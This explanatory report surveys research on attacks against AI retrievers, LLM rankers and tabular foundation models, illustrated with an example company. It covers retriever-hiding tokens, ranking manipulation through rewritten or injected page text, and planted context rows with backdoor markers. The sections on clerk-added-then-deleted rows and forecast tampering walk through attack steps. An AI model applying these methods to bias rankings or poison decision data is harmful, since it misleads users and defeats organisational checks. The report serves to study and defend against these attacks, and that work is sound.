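An attacker may want a document to rank lower. *"Someone Hid It!"* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds about ten tokens to a document so that retrievers stop finding it. The attacker must be able to edit the document, as on a wiki or a page that accepts comments, but doesn't need to know the retriever, the other documents or the questions people will ask.

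The method relies on embeddings clustering by subject. A language model first writes questions that the document would answer. Using a freely available model as a stand-in for the real retriever, the attacker then alternates between changing the added tokens to push the document away from the questions and changing the questions to bring them closer again. Tokens that still work after several rounds should push the document out of its subject area. The attack takes about 23 seconds per document.

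The effect is modest. Li and colleagues tested the method on seven retrievers, using questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics, and six found noticeably fewer of the correct documents. The worst affected, based on Qwen1.5-7B, returned 37.5% of them in its first 50 results, down from 44.2%. Qwen3-Embedding's results hardly changed. Adding a reranker did not solve the problem, because a reranker receives only the documents that the retriever finds. Reversing the method to promote a document barely worked, raising one test document's chance of appearing in the first 50 results from 0.2% to 0.6%.

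This attack is hard to notice in use. Most defences examine the passages that the retriever returns, but this attack keeps a passage from being returned. A buyer who never sees the approved supplier list has no reason to report it missing. However, ten tokens chosen by an algorithm would probably look odd to anyone who opened the document, and the change log would show who added them.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

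Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting pages so that AI systems rank them higher or cite them more often. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the study that introduced the term, adding citations, quotations or statistics could make a source up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. Later studies are hard to compare because each used its own prompt, data and measure.

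Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (An older set of test questions is also called GEO-bench and has nothing to do with it.) The benchmark contains 83 lists, mostly of products, with up to ten items each. Every one of the 729 items takes a turn as the target, and the method may change only that item's description. A language model then ranks the list in ten random orders, and the researchers take the target's median rank. Their measure is the normalised rank gain:

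$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L-1}$$

Here $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the ranks before and after the edit, and $L$ is the length of the list. An item that moves from eighth to third in a list of ten has a gain of $5/9$, or 0.56.

The methods fall into three groups. White-box attacks use the ranker's own parameters to calculate a string of text. Black-box attacks have a language model write persuasive text and, in the stronger version, try it on the deployed ranker and improve it. "White-hat" methods have a language model rewrite the description in a fixed style without any access to the ranker. The researchers also tested a filter, a language model that judges whether a description is meant to influence a ranking system, at a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. Some of the results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, were:

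| Method | Access to the ranker | Rank gain | Edits the judge flags | Gain left after the judge and a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated text (StealthRank) | Parameters | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Persuasive text, one attempt | None | 0.053 | 15% | 0.030 |
| Persuasive text, repeated attempts (TAP), Llama as writer | Queries | 0.179 | 60% | 0.054 |
| The same, Qwen as writer | Queries | 0.177 | 22% | 0.081 |
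| Rewrite combining all styles | None | 0.125 | 31% | 0.015 |
| Rewrite with added statistics | None | 0.090 | 74% | 0.022 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 10% | 0.043 |

The white-box attacks had the most access but performed worst. They tuned their text to one ranking prompt, and it had little effect under the different prompt that the benchmark used. An attacker who knew the real prompt might do much better. Repeated attempts on the live system worked best, moving targets up an average of only about one and a half places in a list of ten, but 24% of targets reached first place.

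The judge and the keyword filter caught different edits, so using both helped, but together they flagged about 10% of honest descriptions. A perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural wording, was useful only against the calculated text. All the persuasive and rewritten descriptions read more smoothly than the originals.

Evaluation details had a large effect on the results. Nimase and colleagues took texts that StealthRank's software had produced and scored, and rescored them under the shared conditions. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. Studies that report large gains using their own scripts may therefore overstate how well the same text would do elsewhere.

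The benchmark's rankers are small or fairly old. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on requests such as the five best restaurants in a city. They saved the web pages each model had found, edited one page to promote a chosen business, and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. An attacking model could revise its edit up to 20 times. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but only 12 of these succeeded on the first attempt. It never came first in 160 runs with the unedited pages. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in fresh sessions, Haiku still put the business first 94% of the time and Sonnet 58%.

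Text that stated a favourable ranking produced an average gain of 0.96, compared with 0.21 for instructions placed in the same part of the page. The study covers only four questions, and the model always read the edited page, so the figures don't reflect the difficulty of getting a page retrieved.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

A company that wants to penalise manipulation has to distinguish it from good writing. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that the two use the same techniques but differ in intent. Intent may be the right basis for a moral judgement, but a search system can't observe it. Researchers also disagree on the labels. Nimase and colleagues count adding quotations, citations, statistics and an authoritative tone as white-hat rewriting. Yu and colleagues classify the same four as manipulation, because the rewriting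 model tends to exaggerate or make up sources and numbers.

Whether new wording helps human readers, the sign given earlier, is only a rough guide. A more practical criterion is that an edit is manipulation if it raises an item's rank without giving a reader who knows the subject and sees both versions any more reason to choose the item. By this test, inventing an expert's praise and adding text that only the model can see are both manipulation.

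However, a small supplier might make excellent steam valves but describe them in a clumsy translation, so that AI search ranks it ninth. If a language model rewrote the page in fluent English without adding facts, the supplier might rise to third. An expert who saw both pages would think equally well of the valves, so the criterion would classify the edit as manipulation even though it made the ranking more accurate.

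One reply is to define ranking manipulation by comparing an item's new rank with the rank it deserves, rather than with its old rank. By this definition, the rewrite was legitimate because it moved a good supplier closer to the rank it deserved. The same rewrite would be manipulation if it lifted poor valves above better ones. This resolves the example, but it makes the same wording acceptable from one seller and unacceptable from another. The platform also has to know how good each product is, which is what the ranking was supposed to estimate.

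Automatic enforcement probably needs a cruder rule about the text, such as a ban on invented sources, hidden text and instructions to the model. Such a rule is easier to apply and to appeal against, but it lets through a polished page for poor valves if the page contains none of these. Brackwell can do better than a public search engine because it can check its supplier rankings against its own delivery records and test results.

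Honest authors also feel some pressure to rewrite their pages. Caville and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the gains from rewriting did not always last once several competitors rewrote theirs too. The rewriters might then end up roughly where they started, and anyone who left an adequate page alone could fall behind.

### Defences and their cost to honest authors

Yu and colleagues' SCI-Defense uses a language model to score each listing for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If a listing uses any one of these strongly, the system flags it, moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

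The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks that a language model had refined over several rounds, using product listings and web pages. The attacks were either step-by-step reasoning that ends by choosing the target or fake reviews. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It performed much worse on web pages, where it caught only half of the reasoning attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and acted as judge, so the style may have been easy for the judge to recognise. A more advanced model from the same developer performed about as well in the judge's role.

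On a subset of 240 attacks, of which 105 succeeded without a defence, the researchers compared SCI-Defense with two blunter methods that change every listing before ranking:

| | Paraphrase every listing | Cut every listing to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
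| Honest items pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

In a large catalogue, falsely flagging even 1.2% of honest texts would mean many wrong demotions. When Yu and colleagues dropped the authority score, the rate of false flags fell to 0.5%, and the system caught as many of the refined attacks as before. This suggests that many of the false flags fell on listings that cite certificates or endorsements. A valve maker with a long list of genuine certificates would therefore be at particular risk of a wrong demotion and would need a way to appeal.

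SCI-Defense also misses nearly all manipulation that doesn't rely on persuasive argument. It flagged about 2% of pages with stuffed keywords, 3% of those with invented statistics, and one of 120 texts that listed every conceivable use for a product. Shortening attacks to the length of an honest description greatly weakened them, but most of those that still worked escaped the filter at its normal setting. TopCited.ai, one of the affiliations listed on the paper, already uses the system, so an independent test would be useful.

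GEO Defender, from Li and colleagues, defends AI answers that cite web pages against pages rewritten by generative engine optimization (GEO) methods. It retrains a reranker on groups of three pages: an original, a GEO-rewritten version, and another relevant page. The reranker learns to place both unedited pages above the rewrite. GEO Defender also adds written lessons from earlier successes and failures to the prompt of the model that writes the answer. The researchers tested it on 616 cases, each with one rewritten page among ten, using five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.32% to 6.20%. With the defence, answers used the unedited pages 94% as much as they did when the set had no rewritten page, compared with 88% without the defence.

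The starting figure of 50% exaggerates the effect of the rewriting, because the undefended system passed five of the ten pages to the model, so even an unedited page had a good chance of being used. At 6%, the defence may well have ranked pages lower than they would have been with their original wording. That would penalise rewriting rather than just cancel the unfair gain.

This penalty may also affect honest authors who improve their pages with AI tools. The rewritten pages in this experiment kept their facts, and the reranker learned to demote them by comparing them with the originals. The main experiments count only unedited pages as honest, so they don't measure this effect. It could be large, since writing and editing is the most common use of generative AI at work in the US Census survey.

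Filters calibrated on one kind of text can also fail badly on another. Nimase and colleagues set their judge to flag 5% of honest descriptions on four datasets, but it flagged 43% on the fifth. Brackwell would have to recalibrate any such filter on its own suppliers' brochures, because they are sales material, full of the language these filters flag.

### Inside an organisation

Most of these experiments imitate a market in which strangers compete for customers. In a company, most authors gain nothing from a high rank. The person who wrote the holiday policy, for example, has no reason to care whether it comes first. A shared drive also normally records who edited a file. But people do compete when a ranking decides who gets something. Suppliers want quote requests, job applicants want interviews, and an internal team may want its project to come up when managers ask what to fund.

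Outsiders also get less feedback than employees. A supplier normally can't query Brackwell's assistant, so it can't refine its brochure by testing it on the live system, the most effective method in GEO-BENCH. It can test it on another model instead. Text that the benchmark's attackers had refined on Llama kept most of its gain on two other open models and about half on GPT-4o-mini. Employees can query the assistant as often as they like, but they would have to explain a strange edit to a colleague.

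Employees may be more tempted to lower a document's ranking than to raise it. Someone who can edit a complaints folder could make a record about their own work harder to find, which looks less suspicious than deleting it.

A company can also decide in advance which document is authoritative, which a public search engine mostly cannot do. Brackwell could have the software always include the approved supplier list when someone asks about suppliers, whatever the list's score. It could also keep suppliers' own texts in a separate index, where they would be ranked only against each other and could never displace a company rule. For important questions, the IT department could run the same searches every night and compare the results. A drop from third place to fourth would show up the next morning, whether the cause was a rival passage, a few added tokens or a new version of the embedding model.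 These checks cover only the questions that someone thought to include, but a company can list the few that payments and safety depend on.

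## False inputs and records in predictive models

Brackwell's fraud score uses only numbers and categories in a table, not documents, so an attacker has to change those entries to change the score. Fixed columns and bookkeeping rules give the attacker less freedom than a free-form memo would. But a false number is less noticeable than a strange paragraph, and few people read old database rows.

### Three places to tamper

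A prediction $\hat{y}$ depends on three things:

$$\hat{y} = f(x;\, C,\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the row that the model scores, such as a new invoice, and $\theta$ stands for the model's trained parameters. $C$ is the context, a set of labelled example rows that some newer models take as input each time they make a prediction. Brackwell's logistic regression has no $C$, because it uses labelled examples only during training, to set $\theta$.

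| What the attacker changes | When the change takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The row $x$ (adversarial input, also called evasion) | Immediately | For that row only |
| The rows from which training sets $\theta$ (poisoned training data) | After the next training run | Until someone retrains the model on clean data |
| The rows in $C$ (poisoned context) | At the next prediction | Until someone removes the row, possibly the attacker |

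An adversarial input is a row containing the smallest permitted change that alters the model's output:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in \Omega$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model err while keeping the row in $\Omega$, the set of rows that the business rules allow. Many researchers instead set a maximum size $\varepsilon$ and accept any smaller change that makes the model err.

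Brackwell's suspicious invoice had a fraud probability of 0.73, and the thief can lower it to the 0.5 limit or below by changing any one of three fields. Charging the usual amount instead of three times as much, as in the earlier example, gives exactly 0.50. Waiting until the change of bank details is more than 30 days old gives 0.38, and using a domestic bank account gives 0.27.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one measures size. Numerically, each yes-or-no field changes by 1 and the amount changes by 2. For the thief, though, lowering the amount to a normal level means giving up two thirds of the money, waiting a month gives the real supplier time to ask about missing payments, and using a domestic account may require a local accomplice. The usual mathematical distances ignore these differences, so a change that counts as small in an experiment may be difficult or unprofitable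 in practice, and one that counts as large may be easy.

### What business rules forbid

Research on adversarial inputs began with images, where an attacker can alter any pixel slightly without a person noticing. Tables are less forgiving, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, explain in a review of 53 studies. They describe three kinds of rule:

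- Some fields are out of the attacker's reach, such as a date of birth.
- Each field has a valid type and range. An age, for instance, is a whole number between 0 and 120.
- Fields have to agree with one another. Total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

A supplier can't change the date on which Brackwell's server received an invoice, and the total has to match the quantities, unit prices and purchase order. Ordinary accounting software would reject an invoice that broke these rules before it reached the fraud model. An adversarial change also has to leave the correct answer the same. If a loan applicant's status changes from employed to unemployed, only one field differs, but rejecting the application is now correct.

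These rules make attacks harder to construct, but they don't make models safe. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked models on three public datasets while obeying 9 rules for credit scoring, 14 for phishing links and 31 for the survival of intensive-care patients. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest attack on the positive class, which the attacker wanted the model to miss.

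| Model | Credit scoring | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (reads examples) | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL (reads examples) | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

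The newer models that read examples were about as vulnerable as XGBoost, a standard choice for business tables. STG was the least vulnerable on all three datasets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

These are worst cases, because the attacker could see everything, including the parameters and the example rows. An outsider would have to develop the attack on a stand-in model, and it would only sometimes carry over. On credit scoring, inputs that Djilani and colleagues built against a different neural network cut TabPFNv2 to 9.9%, nearly as low as a direct attack did. On phishing links, the same method left TabPFNv2 at 90.0%. A dishonest employee with a few thousand old invoices could build a reasonable stand-in, while a supplier who knows only its own invoices would have much less to work with.

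Some reported attacks may also succeed with little help from the attacker's skill. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared calculated changes with random noise of the same maximum size on two datasets of network traffic. At the largest size on one dataset, noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the calculated changes did. Calculation helped much more in other settings. On the second dataset, for example, calculated changes altered XGBoost's answer for 65% of the attacked rows, compared with 26% for noise. The attacker could alter every field without following any rules between fields, so these rates don't show that a real intruder could produce such traffic.

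### Models that read their examples at the moment of use

A tabular foundation model needs no training on a company's own records. Its developers train it once, mostly on very large numbers of artificial tables, to infer rules from examples. The company then gives it labelled rows and an unlabelled one, and it predicts the missing label in a single pass without changing its parameters. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* (2026) compares this with how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

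Large vendors now sell this kind of prediction to businesses. SAP, whose software holds the accounts of many large companies, offers a model called SAP-RPT-1.5 that predicts from business records. Google Cloud has built TabFM into its BigQuery database, where one query can return a column of fraud predictions. According to Google Cloud's *The AI.PREDICT function*, the query names two tables, one with the labelled examples and one with the rows to predict.

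The security of such a query depends on whether the first table can still change. If it is a fixed copy that somebody checked last month, an attacker had to tamper with it before then. If staff write to it every day, a clerk can add a false row at 10:00, influence a prediction at 10:01 and delete the row at 10:02. With an ordinary trained model, the false row would have to be present when the company collected the training data, and a company that archives its training data would still have the row.

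### One false record in a supplier-risk score

Suppose Brackwell scores new suppliers with a tabular foundation model. The model's context is a live table of past suppliers, which the purchasing department labels "failed" or "sound". The company rejects any applicant whose predicted risk of failure is above 0.5. A valve maker in poor financial shape applies, and a clerk who records supplier outcomes has agreed to help it.

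The model can be pictured as a vote in which each past supplier gets more points the more it resembles the applicant. The suppliers that failed have 7 points between them and the sound ones have 3, so the risk is 7/10. The clerk then adds an invented past supplier with exactly the same figures as the applicant and labels it "sound". An exact copy gets the most points any supplier can get, which here is 6.

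| Rows in the context | Points for "failed" | Points for "sound" | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest records only | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Plus one copy labelled "sound" | 7 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Plus two copies labelled "sound" | 7 | 15 | 0.32 |
| Plus one copy labelled "failed" | 13 | 3 | 0.81 |

One copy is enough for Brackwell to accept the applicant. The clerk then deletes the row, so anyone who reruns the score gets 0.70 and can't explain the approval. If the table had already contained a genuine record with the same figures and the label "failed", the planted copy would have lowered the risk only to 13/22, or 0.59, and Brackwell would still have rejected the applicant.

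The clerk could carry out the attack without touching the model or the application because the clerk had the right to record outcomes in a table that the model reads.

### How often one copied row works

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this attack in October and November 2026 on recent versions of two such models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. He used 30 public datasets with two possible labels and only numerical fields, drawing up to 3,000 rows from each and using at most 2,400 of them as context. He picked 1,480 target rows, about 50 per dataset, and attacked the ones each model had predicted correctly, which were 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN.

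For each target, he overwrote between one and five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target carrying the wrong label. As a control, he inserted the same copies with the right label. He also trained three conventional models from scratch on the same poisoned rows. The table gives the share of correct predictions that flipped, averaged over the datasets.

| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost (decision trees) | Logistic regression |
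|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

The control shows that the wrong labels caused the damage. Across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, correctly labelled copies flipped only one correct prediction. A single such copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's.

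Alparslan measured the model's performance on the other test rows with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The attack changed the AUC by at most 0.001 on average, so a company that monitors its model's overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On a credit dataset, one copy flipped 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, and five copies flipped all of them. On a dataset about Polish companies, perhaps the closest to supplier risk, one copy flipped 65% of TabICL's predictions and 70% of TabPFN's. An attacker who can write one row can usually write five, so it is probably better to plan for the rates with several copies.

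#### What happens inside the models

TabPFN decides by a weighted vote over the context rows, so Alparslan could read off the weights. For predictions that one copy flipped, rows with the wrong label held 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards the copy held 31%, and the genuine rows with the wrong label held 45%. The copy was usually the row with the most weight, but it rarely had a majority. It flipped predictions by also increasing the weight of other rows, an effect the supplier example omits because its points are fixed. With three copies, the planted rows alone held 72%.

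TabICL turns each row into an embedding and classifies the target from the target's embedding, so there is no vote to inspect. Alparslan found that the copy rotated the target's embedding towards the average of the wrong class, while the class averages barely moved. Of the 25 genuine rows nearest to a flipped target, about 21 had that class's label after the attack, compared with about one before it.

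Alparslan argues that both models draw sensible conclusions from evidence that someone has partly forged. The behaviour of the control copies supports this, as does the fact that no single planted copy flipped a target that already had a genuine duplicate with the right label. A model that ignored close matches would be safer against this attack but would predict less well.

#### Why trained models differ

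Random forests were even more exposed than the new models, so the weakness is not peculiar to tabular foundation models. The arithmetic of a forest probably explains why. Alparslan's had 100 decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement. Such a sample includes any given row with a probability of

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{n} \approx 0.63$$

for a table of $n$ rows. Each tree kept splitting until every end point held a single label, so a tree that had seen the planted copy gave the target the false label. About 63 of the 100 trees would have seen it, which is a majority. The only 16 targets that held out against one copy all had a genuine duplicate.

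A logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the rows, so one row among 2,400 hardly changes them. A single copy changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. However, the logistic regression's average AUC without an attack was only 0.885, against 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN. Its resistance also applies only to this attack, since a thief can still exploit it by lowering the amount on an invoice, without planting anything.

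The comparison between models needs some caution because Alparslan chose datasets on which both foundation models did well and ran every model at its default settings. A random forest with larger leaves might resist better. He also tested only numerical tables with modest contexts, so the rates may differ for a company table with hundreds of thousands of rows and many text fields.

### Planted markers, and choosing among true rows

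Alparslan's attacker must know the target row in advance, which is easy for someone who submits the application but hard for someone planning a fraud for next year. With a hidden marker, the attacker doesn't need to know the row. Nassiri and colleagues gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL a context of 2,000 rows of network traffic, each labelled as harmless or as an attack. In 10 of these rows, they set a few fields to a fixed, extreme value and labelled the rows harmless. They then put the same values into malicious rows that the models had not seen.

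| Dataset | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 (computer network traffic) | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| N-BaIoT (traffic from connected devices) | 100% | 99.7% |

The figures are the share of marked malicious rows that the models classified as harmless. Accuracy on unmarked rows stayed above 99%. At Brackwell, a clerk might add ten old invoices with an odd discount, all labelled genuine. Later fraudulent invoices with the same discount could go undetected. The published rates come from a crude marker, a value ten standard deviations above the average, which a simple range check would catch.

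XGBoost classified none of the marked rows as harmless, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data, without the planted rows. The result confirms that the poison acts through the context. It doesn't show that a trained model would be safer if its training data contained the same rows.

Wrong labels without a marker did much less harm. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as harmless at a rate of 5%, accuracy on the computer network data stayed above 99%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still reached 98.9%, while TabICL fell to 88.2%. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), flipping the labels of the most central context rows lowered overall performance by only about 3 to 4 points. A false row does the most harm when it is very close to the row the attacker is targeting, or when it contains a marker the attacker can reuse later.

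Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model reads. They filled up to 20% of the context with the most confusing true rows, those closest to the opposite class. Accuracy barely changed, even on the hardest tenth of the test rows. This is mildly reassuring for a company worried about biased sampling, but they tried only one way of choosing rows, on two datasets where every model was already almost perfect. Leaving out all the failed suppliers in one country, for example, might do more damage without anyone writing a false record.

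### Forecasts

A forecast is a series of numbers, so it has no class boundary to cross, and almost any change to the input moves it a little. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, therefore restate the problem. The attacker picks a target series $y'$ and looks for a small change to past values that brings the forecast as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta) - y' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \varepsilon$$

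The attack aimed to move forecasts towards a target 10% above the true future values. It was tested on two trained forecasters, with full knowledge of each. On electricity data, it cut the average distance between one model's forecast and the target from 0.247 to 0.154. In Brackwell's case, someone could raise the demand forecast for a valve without making it look absurd, and a supplier of that valve would benefit from the larger order.

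Forecasting also has foundation models, which predict a new series without training on it. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them on eight datasets. The results on the sales dataset are the most relevant to a company that forecasts demand. The figures show the increase in error as a multiple of the error without an attack, so 1 means the error doubled.

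| Model | Attacker knows the parameters | Attacker can only query the model |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 45.28 | 3.99 |
| UniTS | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| Moirai | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| TimeMoE | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 2.17 |
| Chronos | – | 0.58 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable, and its error on solar data grew by nearly 49 times. TimeMoE looks almost unaffected in the first column, but the attacker with less knowledge did more damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's design hides the information that the stronger method needs, so the low figure may reflect a failed attack more than a robust model.

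They describe the changes as small, but the figures are averages over settings in which the attacker altered between a quarter and all of the past values. Few people could rewrite that much of Brackwell's order history. Two other findings make an attack more plausible. The most recent values had the greatest influence on the forecast, and customers can still affect these by placing and cancelling orders. It was also easier to shift or scale a whole forecast than to alter a few days of it, and someone who wants larger orders would aim for a general shift.

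In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who knows the whole model but interferes only occasionally. They trained a neural network to forecast household electricity use minute by minute and altered its input at fewer than 10% of time steps. At the altered steps, the error was up to 2.42 times as high as under an earlier attack that altered a similar share of steps without choosing them carefully.

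Part of this advantage may have nothing to do with the attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say that they attack when the forecaster is most confident, but their rule triggers when its prediction interval is unusually wide, which normally signals uncertainty. Many of the chosen moments were peaks in demand, which are often forecast poorly anyway. The advantage also shrank as the permitted change grew, and in one setting on the first of their two datasets it was only 8%. It is harder to find another explanation for their result that a detector had more trouble with the selective attack, which makes sense because a few odd readings look like ordinary noise.

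### Laboratory results and real companies

These studies all used research datasets to measure weaknesses, and none documents an attack on a company. Nassiri and colleagues state that they targeted no live network or organisation. The researchers did not look for incidents, so the studies provide little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

People have long adjusted figures to get past automatic checks, for instance by keeping a payment just under an approval limit. Companies usually call this fraud and don't ask whether the person also fooled a model. A poisoned context would be harder to recognise, because the attacker can delete the false row afterwards and the model's overall accuracy stays the same. Tabular foundation models in business databases are also very new, so there has been little time for incidents to come to light.

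### Checks at the moment of prediction

The simplest defence against a copied row is to search the context for duplicates of the row the model is about to score. In Alparslan's experiments, this search found every planted copy without using a model or a threshold. It also flagged 2% of rows on average when there was no attack. At that rate, if Brackwell scored 5,000 invoices a month, it would have about 100 to check by hand.

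The false alarm rate depends heavily on the table. It was zero on most datasets but 9%, 19% and 29% on three others, because those contained many identical rows. Brackwell's invoices might also have many identical rows, since some suppliers bill the same amount every month. Brackwell could limit the alarms to duplicates whose labels disagree, but it would then miss a planted copy that matches no genuine row, which was the usual case in the experiments.

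An attacker who knows about the check for exact duplicates can evade it by changing one digit. Alparslan chose exact copies because no other row can be closer to the target, accepting that they are also the easiest to spot. He did not measure how well near copies work. In the supplier example, an invented company with slightly different turnover would probably earn almost as many points. Searching for near duplicates would catch more of these rows but also flag more genuine ones, because some real suppliers are similar.

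### Access to the source table and a record of its rows

Alparslan's main advice is to treat write access to the source table as permission to influence the model. Most staff who use the score only need to read the table. People who handle applications should not also be able to record outcomes. The programs that collect the rows need the same protection, because changing a program changes what the model reads. The general permission rules for documents also apply here, but it is easy to overlook a table that existed for years before anyone connected a model to it.

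A company can also give up the live context. If Brackwell's model read a copy of the supplier table that somebody approves each month, the clerk could no longer add a row, get the score and delete the row within minutes. However, a supplier that failed last week would be missing from the examples. A month's delay seems tolerable for supplier approval but might not be for card fraud, where patterns change quickly.

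For each prediction, the system should also log which rows the model read and where they came from. Logging only the input and the score is not enough, since the same input can score 0.44 at 10:01 and 0.70 an hour later if the rows have changed. Storing 2,400 rows for every invoice would be wasteful, but if the table keeps its old versions, the system only needs to log a version number. Logging doesn't stop the clerk, but it may deter people who know that deleted rows remain visible.

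The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks on training data and input data. Alparslan points out that the context is, strictly speaking, neither. It arrives at prediction time, like input data, but supplies the examples, like training data. He leaves it to lawyers to decide whether the Act covers the context, but a company would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

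### Sturdier models

Robust training shows a model altered rows with their correct labels so that small changes no longer cause errors. Djilani and colleagues tried two versions on tabular foundation models. Replacing some of the context rows with altered ones helped more than adjusting the parameters, and it raised accuracy under attack on credit scoring from 9.9% to 41.2%. STG, a conventional neural network, reached 81.5% after an older form of robust training. A conventional model may therefore be the better choice where attackers control many of the fields.

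This training protects against false inputs but assumes that the context is honest, so it would not have stopped the clerk. A company might instead run a logistic regression alongside the main model and review the cases where the two disagree sharply, because one planted row hardly affects the simpler model. None of these studies tested that combination, and the main model, which is more accurate, would be right in some of the disagreements.

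Zhang and colleagues leave defences for forecasting models to future work. A company can still check its forecasts against what happens later. If the demand forecast for one valve is too high three months running while the other forecasts are about right, a planner can look at who placed and cancelled orders just before each forecast. Companies can rarely check supplier scores this way, because they never learn whether a supplier they rejected would have failed.

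## Misinformation without an attacker, and whether readers notice it

A knowledge base can mislead staff without anyone trying to deceive them. People forget to update a page, correct a figure in one file but not in another, or save an AI summary that nobody has checked. The people who make these mistakes already have permission to edit the knowledge base.

### How false content gets in

In the simplest case, a rule changes but the documents describing it do not. Corrections also reach some places before others. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on company records that change over time, describes a revised memo that corrects an interview count from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23. The matching entry in the company's Notion workspace still lists 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, answered 34 instead of 23.

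Documents can contradict each other even when all of them are correct. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js. An ordinary RAG system also retrieves the pages for versions 14 and 16, which list a different status for the function, and may mix up the versions.

Company documents are also unusually similar to each other. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for an invented software company, then misfiled some and added near-duplicates with changed facts. A document's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 both in this collection and in real documents from their own company, Onyx, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. This makes it harder for a retriever to separate the right document from others on the same subject. Chat messages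 and emails made up 395,000 of the invented documents, and the official wiki only 5,000. These proportions are the researchers' estimate for a typical technology company, but they suggest that most of what an assistant searches is informal text that nobody maintains.

Errors spread further when people copy from a document without opening its source. Scientific references are a good example because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. An audit in *The Lancet*, reported by Fortune (2026), found more than 4,000 invented references in nearly 3,000 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. That is only about one paper in 800, but journals check papers more carefully than most companies check memos. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

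Employees also store AI-written text under their own names. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. At Brackwell, a supplier contract summary written this way would look like a colleague's own reading.

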